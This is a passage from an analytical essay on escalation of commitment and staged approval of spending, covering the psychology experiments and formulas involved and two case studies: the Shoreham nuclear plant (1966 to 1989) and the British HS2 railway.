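A third technique, the low ball, looks more like a project whose cost grows after approval. The requester gets agreement on good terms and then makes the terms worse. Cialdini and colleagues tried it in 1978 by inviting students to an experiment that started at seven in the morning. When the caller mentioned the hour at the outset, 31 per cent agreed. When the caller mentioned it only after the student had said yes, 56 per cent stuck to their agreement. When the students heard about the early start seems to have made the difference. Burger and Caputo (2015) point out that textbooks portray the low ball as robust although some studies have failed to find the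 effect.

The students who got up early had almost no sunk cost, since they had only said yes. If agreement alone makes people more willing to accept worse terms, then a first approval could help a project before anyone has spent money on it. To guard against this, an approver would have to treat a higher estimate as a new proposal and ask whether they would have accepted it at the start.

### Jars of pennies

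Gino and Bazerman (2009), in *When misconduct goes unnoticed*, tested something closer to a long series of approvals. Participants saw pictures of jars of pennies, each with an estimate of the money inside. They either rejected the estimate or signed to say that they honestly believed it was accurate to within 10 per cent. The jars always held about $10. For half of the 76 participants, the estimates were correct for ten rounds and then jumped to about $14 in the eleventh. For the other half, the estimates rose by about 40 cents a round and reached $14 in the same round. Both groups then judged identical estimates for six rounds. Those who had seen the gradual rise approved 52 per cent of them, and those who had seen the jump approved 24 per cent.

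In a second study with 74 people and only two rounds at $14, the figures were 43 and 12 per cent. Participants then gave their own estimates and received money for accurate ones. Those who had seen the gradual rise guessed $11.14 on average, and the others $10.23. The gradual rise had apparently changed how much they thought was in the jar, but by less than $1 of the $4.

Many participants must therefore have approved estimates they did not believe. They had a reason to, since approvers earned 4 per cent of every estimate they passed, or 56 cents on a $14 estimate. One approval in ten was checked, and the approver lost $5 if the estimate was too far out, so passing such an estimate cost 50 cents on average. An approver who saw through the estimate and cared only about money would still have approved it, for an expected profit of 6 cents.

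In the first study's gradual group, approval rose from 26 per cent in round 11 to 61 per cent in round 12, although the estimate had changed by only one cent. The second study shows the same jump. Perhaps the jar looked emptier in the eleventh picture. The significance test for the second study also treats percentages as counts out of 100 people, but each group had 37 people, who each made two decisions. Correcting this lowers the test statistic from 24 to about 18, which would still be significant.

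A larger problem emerged in February 2025, when Bazerman wrote that he had taken part in a direct replication of a representative study from the paper, and that it did not confirm the original result. He had "lost faith in the paper's claims" and no longer stood by them. His statement gives no figures, and a failed replication does not show that the effect is zero. The statement appears on the page for *When Misconduct Goes Unnoticed* on Many Co-Authors, a website where Gino's collaborators report who handled the data in their joint papers. Gino helped collect the data for all four of the paper's studies, and Bazerman reported that he had never had the raw data. Harvard University revoked Gino's tenure in 2025 after finding that she had committed research misconduct in other papers, which she denies. None of this proves that anything is wrong with the penny-jar data, but it seems safest to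 give the experiment no weight.

Other research on gradual wrongdoing is mixed. In four bribery experiments, reported in *The Road to Bribery and Corruption*, Nils Köbis and colleagues found that people were more likely to commit a serious act of corruption when the chance came suddenly than when they had already taken smaller steps towards it. Köbis suggests, in the Association for Psychological Science's *When a “Golden Opportunity” to Bribe Arises, It’s Hard to Pass Up*, that people may prefer to act corruptly once rather than repeatedly in quick succession. By contrast, *The Slippery Slope* (2015) describes how people can rationalize a series of gradually worsening acts. *When Dishonesty Becomes the Default* (2025) also found that gradual change made people more likely to slide into continuous cheating.

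These studies examine people's own dishonesty, and an approver who signs for a fourth tranche is usually doing nothing dishonest. Köbis's explanation may still apply, because every request makes the approver decide again. If saying yes is at all uncomfortable, the approver may feel that discomfort ten times with ten requests but only once with a single large one.

### How people keep count

Approvers must keep some kind of total to notice that small sums are adding up. Chip Heath (1995), in *Escalation and De-escalation of Commitment in Response to Sunk Costs*, proposed that people do this with mental budgets. They decide roughly how much is worth spending on something, count their payments against that figure, and stop when they reach it. In Heath's experiments, people stopped investing once their total spending exceeded the return they expected, even when the next payment was worth making.

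Heath argued that past spending can also make people quit while continuing is still worthwhile, the reverse of the sunk-cost effect. Suppose each attempt at a game costs $1 and has a one-in-four chance of winning $5. Each attempt returns $1.25 on average, however many have failed. But a player who has lost five times has spent as much as the prize and, according to Heath, is likely to quit. He argued that people escalate mainly when they have set no budget or can't easily track their spending. His account also fits the example of the radar-blank plane, where the last $1 million was part of the $10 million that the company had planned to spend from the start.

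Stopping at a budget is a mistake in the game, but for a project with unreliable estimates it has something to recommend it. Let V again be the value of the finished project, let T be its true total cost, and suppose the approver stops when spending reaches V. The true cost to complete at that moment is T − V. Finishing is the better choice if V is greater than T − V, or in other words if

T < 2V.

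With V at 100 and T at 130, an approver who stops at 100 loses all 100, whereas another 30 would have finished the project and cut the loss to 30. With T at 250, stopping loses 100 and finishing loses 150. The budget is therefore a crude rule that abandons moderately bad projects too late, when finishing them would lose less than stopping. Its advantage is that the approver needs only a record of past payments, which the requester can't understate as easily as a forecast. In the earlier example of five requests for 40, an approver with a budget of 100 would correctly refuse the third, which would bring spending to 120.

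The budget works only if people count the payments against it. In *Mental Budgeting and Consumer Decisions*, Heath and Jack Soll (1996) split this counting into two steps, noticing an expense and then assigning it to the right budget. In one of their studies, people who imagined having spent $50 on a basketball game that week were less willing to buy a theatre ticket than people who imagined a $50 parking fine, which didn't come out of the entertainment budget.

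A requester could get around a budget limit if an expense goes unnoticed or is charged to the wrong budget. An expense that is too small to notice is never counted against the budget. Richard Thaler gives the example of coffee and lunches at work, which people tend to treat as petty cash. John Gourville found in 1998 that people were more willing to make a donation when it was described as a small daily amount than when the same donation was described as a yearly total, apparently because they compared the daily amount with trivial purchases. A software project may also stay within its own budget for years by charging its extra staff to training and its extra computers to maintenance.

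People forget small payments, such as those for coffee, but organisations record theirs in ledgers. Somebody still has to show the ledger to the approver. Many organisations also let junior staff approve anything below a certain amount, which gives requesters a reason to keep each request just under that limit. American federal purchasing rules have long forbidden officials to split a purchase merely to stay below such a limit.

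Printing the running total on each request would probably help an approver who has a budget in mind resist escalation. It could have the opposite effect on one who hates waste, because a large figure for money already spent strengthens the sunk-cost effect. Showing the total beside the original estimate would be safer, because the approver would also see how wrong the earlier forecasts were.

### Limits and active decisions

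Joel Brockner, Myril Shaw and Jeffrey Rubin (1979), in *Factors Affecting Withdrawal from an Escalating Conflict*, studied spending that mounts up a little at a time, which psychologists call entrapment. Participants received a sum of money and could keep it or spend it bit by bit for a chance at a larger prize. Some had to actively decide to continue investing, while for others the investment continued automatically until they decided to stop. The second group invested more.

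The prize and the prices were the same whether payment was automatic or needed a decision each time, so the difference probably comes from inertia. A person who is unsure, distracted or reluctant to face a loss keeps paying in the first case and stops in the second. The equivalent in an organisation is the difference between funding that continues until somebody cancels it and funding that lapses unless somebody renews it.

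Piecemeal approval belongs to the second kind on paper, but in practice it can become more like the first. If the team has already hired people for the next stage, or the approver signs renewals in a weekly batch, approving takes little effort, while refusing requires a meeting. The participants in the experiment could also stop without disappointing anyone, which a manager usually can't.

Brockner and colleagues also studied spending limits set in advance. People who committed to a maximum tended to spend less, and the limit seems to have worked better when they announced it than when they kept it private. Raising a public limit means admitting to a change of mind, so the wish to appear consistent, which often keeps a bad project going, in this case helps to stop it.

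The best time to set a limit is before the first tranche, when there is no sunk cost and the approver still has to think about the whole sum. But a limit that automatically ends funding, like the mental budget, may stop a project that is one payment from completion. Reaching the limit could instead trigger a new estimate of the cost to complete, preferably by someone other than the requester. The approver could then finish the project with 30 left to pay and abandon the one with 150 left.

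### Whether splitting helps the requester

None of these experiments compares an approver who is asked for a whole sum with one who is asked for the same sum in tranches. But a little arithmetic shows what splitting would have to achieve. Suppose the approver would grant the whole request with probability P, and the requester divides it into n requests, all of which must succeed. If each has the same chance p of success once the earlier ones have passed, splitting helps only if

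pⁿ > P, or p > P^(1/n).

| Number of requests | Approval rate needed if the whole would pass half the time | Approval rate needed if the whole would pass one time in five |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 71% | 45% |
| 5 | 87% | 72% |
| 10 | 93% | 85% |
| 20 | 97% | 92% |

The foot-in-the-door effect alone isn't strong enough to make a long series of requests more likely to succeed in full than a single request. Suppose the whole request would succeed 42 per cent of the time, a small opening request succeeds 90 per cent of the time, and agreeing to it raises the chance of success for each later request to 58 per cent. With one later request, the requester gets everything 52 per cent of the time, a modest gain. With two, the figure falls to 30 per cent, which is worse than asking for everything at once. A long series can do better than a single request only if each request is much easier to grant than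 the whole, because it is small, routine or comes with a reassuring estimate.

The table also suggests that sponsors of weaker projects have more to gain from splitting their requests. A project with a 90 per cent chance of approval as a whole would need almost 98 per cent on each of five requests to match that, so its sponsor has little to gain. A project with a 20 per cent chance would need only 72 per cent on each. If sponsors can choose, the projects that arrive in pieces may be weaker on average, although many good projects are split because the funder insists on it.

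The requester's position is better than the table implies because the later requests are easier to win. In the project with five tranches of 40, finishing is the right choice from the fourth decision on, so the requester in effect has to win only the first three. For a project with a 20 per cent chance of approval as a whole, this lowers the approval rate needed for each request from 72 per cent to about 58 per cent.

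For the approver, the timing of decisions matters more than their number. Three early decisions, each with a new estimate and a real possibility that the funding will lapse, give the approver three chances to avoid most of the loss, while twenty approvals made after most of the money has been spent give almost none.

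## The Shoreham nuclear plant, 1966 to 1989

In the mid-1960s the Long Island Lighting Company, which supplied electricity to the suburbs east of New York City, announced that it would build a nuclear plant at Shoreham, on the island's north shore, for about $75 million. Over the next 23 years the cost rose to more than $5 billion, and the company abandoned the plant before it entered commercial operation (Ross and Staw, 1993, *Organizational Escalation and Exit*). The company's board had approved a whole plant, but the money came from a long series of loans and electricity price increases, and no outside body ever had to approve the full sum.

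### How the estimates grew

| Date | Estimated total cost | Expected opening | Progress and spending | Decision, and the reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1965–66 | $65–75 million | – | Nothing built | The company announces a plant to meet growing demand |
| 1967 | $124 million | 1973 | Nothing built | The company chooses a 540-megawatt reactor |
| 1969 | $217 million | 1975 | Nothing built | The company switches to 820 megawatts, citing economies of scale and growing demand |
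| 1973 | $560 million | 1977 | Engineering was 55% complete at a pause in 1971; building starts in June 1973 | Federal regulators grant a construction permit |
| 1977 | – | 1980 | Under construction | The company takes over supervision of the site after consultants criticise its leadership |
| 1983–84 | $3.4 billion | April 1984, then not before October 1985 | Essentially complete, so most of the $3.4 billion had presumably gone | State regulators raise electricity prices to save the company from insolvency |
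| 1985 | – | – | Complete | The company tests the reactor at low power, expecting a full licence and arguing that delay would add to the cost |
| 1989 | $5.6 billion | Never | Complete | The company and the state agree to close the plant |

Most of these figures come from the New York State Comptroller's *Disposition of the Shoreham Nuclear Power Plant* (1996), which dates the announcement to 1965. News 12's *Power of the People* gives 1966. The New York Supreme Court, Appellate Division's decision in *Long Island Lighting Co. v. Public Service Com'n of State of N.Y* (1987) also puts the $124 million estimate in 1965. Yearly spending figures are much harder to find than estimates, so the fourth column mostly shows physical progress.

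Most of the first large increase in the estimate came from a bigger reactor. Between 1967 and 1969 the estimate rose by 75 per cent, but the cost per megawatt rose by only about 15 per cent. After that the reactor stayed the same size. Interest accounts for about $2 billion of the final $5.6 billion, because the company kept borrowing to finish the plant and every delay added to the debt.

The company blamed events outside its control. *Showdown at Shoreham* (Davis, 2018) summarises a 1982 company brochure that lists changing safety rules, high inflation and interest rates, late deliveries, and contractors who would not work for a fixed price. New rules sometimes forced builders to tear out installed equipment. In testimony enclosed with *Shoreham Prudence Investigation* (Brew, 1983), company witness Matthew Cordaro said that federal regulators issued 32 new guides in 1973 alone. He said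 the regulators had also cut back informal technical discussions with the company during its three-year licensing hearing, so its engineers learned of new requirements late.

Other American nuclear plants also went far over budget. IEEFA's *U.S. nuclear project cancellation announcement heard round world* cites a 1986 Energy Department study of 75 plants that cost more than three times their first estimates. But Shoreham cost about 26 times its 1969 estimate, so the industry's common problems can't fully explain its overrun.

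State regulators eventually attributed $1.395 billion of the cost, about a quarter, to bad management. The company had enlarged the reactor without enlarging the containment area around it, and the workers inside got in one another's way. A 1977 survey of the site found that workers spent 21 per cent of their time on direct work, against an industry average of 31.5 per cent. In 1976 a special team had taken over part of the reactor building and greatly speeded up the pipework there. The company disbanded the team that December, and within a month progress was worse than before the team started.

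A badly run project can still be worth finishing, so none of this is in itself escalation of commitment. But by 1977, these problems gave anyone reading the next estimate good reason to think it was too low.

### What each approver had to decide

The company's board, which had to decide whether to build the plant, probably had its best chance to stop in 1968, before construction began and when little money had been spent. The vice-president of engineering recommended deferring the project that year because of the regulatory and economic climate, but the board authorised the larger reactor instead. The board did not control everything that followed. Stone and Webster, the engineering firm, received a large cost-plus contract without the board's prior approval. Such a contract covers whatever the contractor spends and adds a fee.

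The company needed approval from federal regulators to build the plant and later to operate it. The regulators were mainly concerned with safety and the environment, so rising costs gave them little reason to refuse.

The closest thing to piece-by-piece approval took place at the New York Public Service Commission, which controlled the state's electricity prices. According to *County of Suffolk v. Long Island Lighting Company*, a 1990 ruling by the federal appeals court for the Second Circuit, customers normally paid only for plants that were already producing power. From 1974, however, the company asked for price increases based partly on Shoreham's construction costs, and it received many of them. Each time, the commission had to decide whether the new prices were "just and reasonable", which is a different question from whether a finished Shoreham would be worth more than the cost of completing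 it.

Two of these cases show how an approver can keep funding a project without really deciding on it. In March 1977 Wilfred Uhl, then a senior vice-president of the company, testified that the plant would open in May 1979. The day before, Stone and Webster had told Uhl and other executives to expect a 15-month delay. A jury later found this testimony fraudulent, but the trial judge set the verdict aside. The Second Circuit upheld the judge's decision, partly because the company had told the commission in October 1977 that the opening had slipped to 1980. The commission knew about the delay when it approved a permanent increase in January 1978, so a false forecast doesn't explain that approval. However, knowing that the plant would open late is not the same as knowing the true cost to complete it.

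In August 1983 the plant's emergency diesel generators failed during testing, and the plant no longer had an opening date. The company withdrew its request for higher prices and submitted another that did not depend on Shoreham opening soon. It now argued that it was running out of money. It was likely to default on $90 million of bonds due on 1 September 1984. The commission granted the increase five days before the bonds were due, and stated that the case was about the company's finances, not Shoreham. One commissioner, Pooler, came back from holiday to make the vote seven to nothing, because staff had advised that Wall Street needed the strongest possible signal.

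By then, refusing money for Shoreham could have bankrupted the company that supplied Long Island's electricity. The commission may well have been right to avoid that. But if an approver has to rescue the requester, approving money in stages loses most of its benefit, whatever the merits of the project.

### Why continuing could pay the company

A company that can recover its costs from customers has a different calculation from the car owner or museum in the earlier examples. Suppose customers repay a fraction f of everything spent on a finished plant, but only a fraction a of what the company has spent on an abandoned one. With S already spent and R as the cost to complete, the company loses (1 − f)(S + R) if it finishes and (1 − a)S if it stops. It does better by finishing when

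(f − a)S > (1 − f)R.

A finished plant gives the company a better claim to be repaid for what it has already spent, so the sunk cost doesn't cancel out when the company compares finishing the plant with abandoning it. The value of the electricity is no longer part of that comparison.

For example, suppose the company has spent $3 billion and needs another $1 billion, and that customers would repay 75 per cent of the cost of a finished plant but 50 per cent of the cost of an abandoned one. Finishing loses the company $1 billion and stopping loses it $1.5 billion. It should finish even if the completed plant would be worth only $500 million to its customers. In fact, it should be willing to spend up to another $3 billion. (This leaves out interest and the profit that a utility earns on its plants.)

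Past spending changes what the company will receive in future, so its managers could understand sunk costs perfectly and still continue. This isn't the sunk-cost effect in the narrow sense, though it looks like it from outside.

The commission allowed roughly the 75 per cent used in the example. In December 1985 four of its seven commissioners voted to keep the $1.395 billion out of customers' bills, which left customers to pay about $4.2 billion. The other three would have excluded at least $1.875 billion. The company had long known that it might not recover everything. Mazza (1980) reported in the *Daily News* that the commission wanted to investigate the project and would charge the company for any "imprudent steps".

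Such a penalty is a useful warning to other companies, but its effect on a project already under way depends on how the commission treats unfinished plants. If the commission refuses to let the company charge customers for past mistakes whether or not the plant opens, the refusal doesn't affect the choice between finishing and stopping. If it is more generous to finished plants, it encourages the company to finish. To make the company weigh the true cost to complete, the commission would have to treat past spending the same way whether or not the plant opened, and let the company charge customers for further work only up to what that work was worth to them.

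### Ross and Staw's stages

Ross and Staw chose Shoreham because almost all earlier research on escalation had studied individuals. They used the case to examine a model in which different causes keep a project going at different times. At first the causes lie in the project itself, such as the profits managers expect. When results turn bad, psychological causes such as self-justification and social ones such as the wish to save face become more important. Later, organizational causes take over, as jobs, finances and the company's plans come to depend on the project. Ross and Staw concluded that Shoreham supported the model.

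The beginning and end of the table fit it fairly well. In the 1960s the company gave ordinary business reasons, such as growing demand and the economies of scale of a larger reactor. By 1984 its survival was tied to the plant.

The middle years are harder to judge. Uhl's 1977 testimony could have been an attempt to save face, but it could equally have been an attempt to obtain higher prices, which needs no psychological explanation. The company blamed its delays in these years on causes such as new safety rules and inflation, and it would have done so whether these were excuses or the real causes. This evidence doesn't contradict the model, but the public record isn't enough to distinguish self-justification from the pursuit of financial interest.

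A change of leadership provides a slightly better test. Uhl, president since 1978, and the chairman, Charles Pierce, both left those posts in 1984. If Shoreham had continued mainly because they needed to justify themselves, their successors should have found it easier to stop. But the company tested the reactor in 1985 and kept it for another four years. That favours the model's claim that organizational causes dominate late in a project, although other executives and board members may have stayed on with reputations to protect.

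There was also a straightforward economic argument for testing the reactor. The plant was already built, so the cost to complete it was small compared with what the company had spent, and the rule on cost to complete could easily have favoured carrying on. This kind of reason belongs to the first stage of the model but returns here at the end, so the stages seem more useful as a list of causes to look for than as a fixed sequence.

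Testing also made closure more expensive, because even at 5 per cent of full power it made parts of the plant radioactive. The company later had to pay $181.5 million to decommission the plant and $115 million to dispose of the fuel. Nothing suggests that it ran the test to raise these costs, but a requester can make stopping less attractive by raising the cost of stopping as well as by lowering the cost to complete.

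### How the company got out

In 1986 the state legislature created the Long Island Power Authority, a public body with the power to buy the company and a duty to close Shoreham. The accident at Chernobyl that April had increased public fear of nuclear power, and Suffolk County, where the plant stood, had already withdrawn from evacuation planning. In the spring of 1988 the authority made three offers for the company's shares, rising from $8.75 to $12 a share. The company's board rejected all three.

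The fraud verdict that December added to the pressure. The Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988) reported that the verdict could cost the company $1.8 billion if the judge extended the case to all customers. In February 1989 the company agreed to settle the wider claims by cutting customers' bills by $390 million over ten years.

Ross and Staw attribute the company's final exit to an agreement with New York State. The company promised never to operate Shoreham and handed it to the authority. In return, the state allowed a temporary 5.4 per cent price increase, helped resolve lawsuits against the company, and promised to restore its finances enough that ordinary investors would lend to it again. The company's board and shareholders approved the deal in June 1989.

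In terms of the earlier formula, the state had raised a, the share of past spending that the company could recover from an abandoned plant. Once a is as high as f, finishing gives the company no advantage. Customers bore much of the cost. The New York State Comptroller calculated that the average household paid an extra $424 in 1994 for a plant that gave it no electricity.

Closing Shoreham was not obviously correct. Federal regulators granted a full operating licence in April 1989, when the plant was finished and most of the money could not be recovered. If its electricity was worth more than the cost of running it, including the risk of an accident, the company should have switched it on. Davis, who writes in favour of nuclear power, regards the closure as a waste. The legislature had argued that opening the plant would probably bring further price increases to pay for its construction,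 but customers paid much of that cost anyway. Safety was a better argument for closure, since people who doubted that they could evacuate in time might reasonably have refused the plant even if it were free. Shoreham may therefore be a case of continuing too long in the 1970s and then stopping too late to save much.

The closure also disproved a prediction. The nuclear executive quoted earlier from Arkes and Blumer had also said that "no one with any sense would abort a $2.5 billion construction project", and that the trick was to get more plants under construction before opponents noticed. This is rare evidence of a requester openly planning to make a project too expensive to stop, but it comes at third hand, from a 1981 work by Mark Dowie, and describes the industry generally, not Shoreham. John Marburger, who chaired the governor's panel on the plant, shared the executive's expectation.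 In August 1983 he wrote in a draft introduction to the panel's report that there was no precedent for abandoning a useful $3.4 billion facility. William Dircks, a federal official, sent the draft to colleagues for checking (Dircks, 1983, *Shoreham Commission Report*). The company abandoned the plant six years later, at a cost of $5.6 billion.

### Other nuclear plants

Researchers have studied Shoreham closely, partly because it ended so badly. American utilities cancelled more than a hundred other nuclear plants, and a study of one that continued can't show how often utilities escalate. It also can't show what would have happened if the company had changed its leaders in 1977 or if the commission had refused an increase. Nearly every proposed cause of escalation was present at Shoreham, so the case could support almost any theory.

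Knowing the result also makes the earlier choices look worse. Marburger noted that nobody had foreseen the oil crises of the 1970s, the end of the region's growth or the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. Even a rising estimate was not always a reason to stop. In a 1992 analysis that uses nuclear construction as its example, the economist Robert Pindyck separates two kinds of uncertainty about cost. A company can learn how difficult a plant is to build only by building some of it, which can justify spending a little more than the forecasts alone would support. Uncertainty about wages, materials or government rules clears up with time, so it is a reason to wait. Shoreham had both kinds, and nobody can tell from the final bill how much weight each deserved in 1973.

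Comparing many plants avoids some of these problems. Werner De Bondt and Anil Makhija did this in 1988, using share prices around the completion and cancellation of nuclear plants. If managers were wasting money by continuing, a company's share price should rise when it cancels a plant. De Bondt and Makhija found mixed evidence for the sunk-cost effect.

Investors' reactions are hard to interpret in a regulated industry. *The economic consequences of regulatory accounting in the nuclear power industry* found that regulators generally treated the costs of abandoned plants in ways that favoured investors, yet share prices fell when companies announced the abandonments. Investors apparently did not expect to get all their money back. The fall doesn't show that finishing the plants would have been better for anyone else, because a cancellation can save customers more than it costs shareholders.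 Investors may also have learned from the announcement that a plant was in worse trouble than they had realised, which would have lowered the share price even if stopping was the best choice left.

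## High Speed 2: a British railway approved in stages

High Speed 2 (HS2) is a railway under construction between London and Birmingham. The British government first planned a Y-shaped network, in which Phase 1 would reach Birmingham and Phase 2 would continue to Manchester and Leeds. The requester is HS2 Ltd, a company the government set up in 2009 and funds entirely. The approvers are the Department for Transport, the Treasury and ministers. Unlike the owner of Shoreham, HS2 Ltd can't recover its costs from customers, so any pressure to keep going has to come from somewhere else.

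According to Civil Service World's *HS2 reset*, the government originally estimated that the whole network would cost £32.7 billion and expected trains to be running by the end of 2026. The table covers only Phase 1.

| Decision | Estimated total cost | Already spent | Cost to complete | Benefits per £1, leaving out past spending | Benefits per £1, counting past spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
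| 2012–13: early business cases | £20.5bn, then £26.8bn | Very little | Nearly all of it | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| April 2020: construction approved | £35–45bn | About £8bn | £27–37bn | 1.2 | Just under 1 |
| October 2023: Phase 1 continued, Phase 2 cancelled | £45–54bn | £24.6bn | £20–29bn | 1.1–1.8 | Below 1 |
| May 2026: Phase 1 continued | £87.7–102.7bn (£70.9–82.2bn in 2019 prices) | £40.9bn | £46.8–61.7bn | 1.5–6.4 | 0.3–0.4 |

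The first three rows are in 2019 prices, except the £8 billion, which is a rough cash figure for the whole programme. In the last row, past spending is in cash terms and future spending is in 2025 prices. The two oldest cost figures come from *Review of implications for the Civil Service and wider public sector* (2026), in which Stephen Lovegrove, a former national security adviser, examined how officials had overseen the project. Most of the later figures come from *High Speed Two reset* (2026) by the National Audit Office, which checks public spending for Parliament. The 2020 ratio in the final column is a rough calculation that scales 1.2 down to allow for the £8 billion.

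The top estimate for Phase 1, in 2019 prices, has quadrupled since 2012. HS2 Ltd now expects the first trains between 2036 and 2039, and the full line into central London between 2040 and 2043.

### The decision to build

By 2019 officials knew that HS2 Ltd could not build Phase 1 within its budget. The department's accounting officer, the senior official who answers to Parliament for its spending, assessed HS2 four times that year. Each time the official still concluded that spending could continue while the government decided the project's future. Lovegrove considers this reasonable, but it meant that the sunk cost kept growing before the government had decided whether to build the railway.

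Boris Johnson's government asked Douglas Oakervee, a former chair of HS2 Ltd, to review the project. That role made him well informed but not obviously neutral. He and almost all of his panel recommended building the full network, and the government announced in February 2020 that it would. Two months later, the Department for Transport's *High Speed 2 (HS2) Phase One Notice-to-Proceed* (2020) described the new estimate of £35–45 billion as much more mature than earlier ones. Phase 1 on its own had a benefit-cost ratio of 1.2, which counted as "low" value for money, and officials justified it partly as the first piece of a network with a ratio of 1.5.

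The estimate was about half the department's current figure. If officials had known current costs in 2020, the ratio would have been 0.3 to 0.4, according to the Department for Transport's *High Speed 2 (HS2) Phase 1* (2026). The transport secretary, Heidi Alexander, blamed overly optimistic estimates and a start on construction while designs were still immature in her *HS2 6-monthly report to Parliament* (2025).

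In 2019 a member of HS2 Ltd's board complained that the data in its papers acted as a "veil" over bad news. In January 2020 officials told the prime minister, the chancellor and the transport secretary that they could not be confident costs would not rise further. In the same advice, however, they said the budget could cover the cost increases seen in 70 to 75 per cent of comparable projects, which a minister could easily have read as a one-in-four risk of overspending. Lovegrove concludes that nobody could reliably make such comparisons with the information available.

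The clearest warning came from Lord Berkeley, the vice-chair of Oakervee's panel, who published a dissenting report that month. He doubted the costs, the schedule and HS2 Ltd's ability to manage the work. Lovegrove finds that his estimates were much closer to the current cost than the ones ministers used. But Lovegrove adds that there was good reason to doubt his method, and that the panel had questioned his conclusions at length and rejected them. Although his warning proved right, ministers had no alternative figure that most experts accepted.

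Low estimates are therefore the best explanation for the 2020 approval. An approver who believed the ratio of 1.5 had reason to approve the project without being swayed by sunk costs. The roughly £8 billion already spent may also have influenced ministers, and James Stewart's 2025 review of the project found political pressure to maintain momentum. Officials did not set out the option of delaying construction to finish the designs, although a delay would have kept most of the value of what HS2 Ltd had already bought.

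### Strategy, honest error and lock-in

Bent Flyvbjerg, a Danish researcher on large projects, argues that low early estimates are often deliberate. In 2002 he and two colleagues compared estimated and actual costs for 258 transport projects in 20 countries. Costs exceeded the estimate in almost nine projects out of ten. On average, actual costs were 28 per cent higher than estimated, and for rail they were 45 per cent higher. The estimates had not improved in 70 years. Flyvbjerg reasoned that honest estimates would sometimes be too high and sometimes too low, and that the errors would shrink as forecasters learned. Since the errors were mostly in one direction and had not shrunk, he concluded that promoters were understating costs to win approval.

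A pattern like this can also arise without dishonesty. Suppose many projects each cost 100, and honest forecasters estimate half of them at 80 and half at 120. If the approver funds only projects with estimates below 100, every funded project will overrun by 25 per cent. Jonas Eliasson and Mogens Fosgerau made this argument formally in 2013. Such selection can explain why approved projects overrun on average, but it explains less well why one project's estimate keeps rising after approval.

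Lovegrove lists six successive estimates for HS2, each higher than the last. If each revision had been equally likely to go up or down, the chance of five rises in a row would be one in 32. That suggests bias, but the bias could be sincere optimism, since enthusiasts can produce low estimates without intending to mislead anyone. Lovegrove mentions "strategically misrepresenting" only to say that the board should have challenged it if it suspected it, and he found no reason to doubt the integrity of the civil servants involved. He is more critical of HS2 Ltd, where interviewees described the chair and executives as "cheerleaders" for high-speed rail.

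Another objection to Flyvbjerg is that costs rise for reasons other than bad forecasting, such as inflation and changes in what the customer wants. His figures already exclude inflation, but many headlines about HS2 use figures that include it. HS2 Ltd has divided the £48.6 billion gap between its 2020 budget and its current target of £93.2 billion as follows.

| Cause | Share of the increase | Amount |
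|---|---|---|
| Inflation | 34% | £16.5bn |
| Underestimation | 32% | £15.6bn |
| Inefficient delivery | 23% | £11.2bn |
| Scope change | 11% | £5.3bn |

HS2 Ltd uses "scope change" to mean necessary work that planners had left out, which is closer to underestimation than to a change of mind. Scope change and underestimation together account for 43 per cent of the increase, or about £21 billion. Even if all of that was strategic, it would explain less than half of the increase. But HS2 Ltd made this division itself, and the National Audit Office did not audit it. A company that had hidden costs at the start would have a reason to blame inflation later.

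Chantal Cantarelli and colleagues, including Flyvbjerg, offer an explanation that doesn't require anyone to lie. In 2010 they studied two Dutch railways, the Betuweroute freight line and the high-speed line south from Amsterdam, and found signs of what they call lock-in. Politicians had in effect committed themselves well before the formal decision to build. By the time of that decision, sunk costs, a need to justify earlier choices and the loss of alternatives made refusal unlikely. They point out that measuring overruns from the formal decision therefore understates them, because the earlier estimates that had persuaded people were lower.

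HS2 fits this description fairly well. The department called its 2020 approval the effective "go/no-go" point, but Parliament had granted legal powers to build Phase 1 three years earlier. On Lovegrove's figures, the cost estimate had risen from £20.5 billion to £44.6 billion before the formal baseline existed. Continuing was not necessarily a mistake, though, because some of the things that lock an approver in, such as completed tunnels, also reduce the remaining cost.

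### Cancelling the northern leg

In October 2023 Rishi Sunak's government cancelled all of Phase 2 and kept Phase 1, citing rising costs, repeated delays and changes in travel since the pandemic. The National Audit Office's *HS2* (2024) reports that HS2 Ltd and other rail organisations had no part in the decision.

The cancellation of Phase 2 shows that governments can stop a project even after spending heavily on it. The programme has spent £2.6 billion on Phase 2, including £592 million by March 2024 on land and about 1,000 properties that the railway would no longer need. But HS2 Ltd had done no substantive construction there. It expected to pay at most £100 million to close the sites, and later cut the estimate to under £40 million. Nearly all of the cost of Phase 2 still lay ahead, so stopping saved a lot and cost little. The reverse was true of Phase 1, where workers were already building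 tunnels and viaducts.

Stopping Phase 2 also made Phase 1 less valuable. HS2 trains will now join the existing main line north of Birmingham, where the platforms are too short for the 400-metre trains in the original plan. A 200-metre train would carry fewer passengers than the trains it replaces, and would be slower on some stretches. HS2 Ltd is still building all the platforms at its Birmingham station, including some it will not use, because changing the plans would cost more.

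Approving a network in stages therefore has a difficulty that the repairs to a car do not. Let V₁ be the value of Phase 1 alone, V₁₂ the value of both phases together, and R₂ the cost of completing Phase 2. Once Phase 1 is certain to go ahead, cancelling Phase 2 is correct if

V₁₂ − V₁ < R₂.

The government had approved Phase 1 in 2020 largely because of V₁₂, but in 2023 it was left with V₁. Cancelling Phase 2 could still have been right, but the project could no longer be expected to deliver the £1.50 of benefits for each £1 that had helped to justify Phase 1. Officials could have made this risk clearer, since the design and cost estimates for Phase 2 were much less developed than those for Phase 1.

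After cutting the value of Phase 1, the government had to decide whether to finish it. The Department for Transport's *Continuing investment in HS2 Phase 1* (2023) estimated that the benefits of finishing it would be 1.1 to 1.8 times the cost still to come. The Public Accounts Committee, a committee of MPs, found in 2024 that HS2 had become very poor value because the total cost of Phase 1 significantly outweighed its benefits, according to its later report *Delivering HS2 and Euston* (2026). The two findings are compatible because the committee compared the benefits with the total cost, not just the remaining cost.

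But the department's ratio of 1.1 was sensitive to the cost estimate. HS2 Ltd put the total cost at £49–57 billion and the department put it at £45–54 billion, because the two disagreed over method. The department subtracted the £24.6 billion already spent and the roughly £11 billion that cancellation would have cost, which left £18.4 billion at the top of its range. The same subtraction from HS2 Ltd's top figure would have left £21.4 billion. If the department calculated the ratio from its own top figure, using HS2 Ltd's would have lowered it to about 0.95. By June 2024 HS2 Ltd's estimate of the total cost had risen to £54–66 billion.

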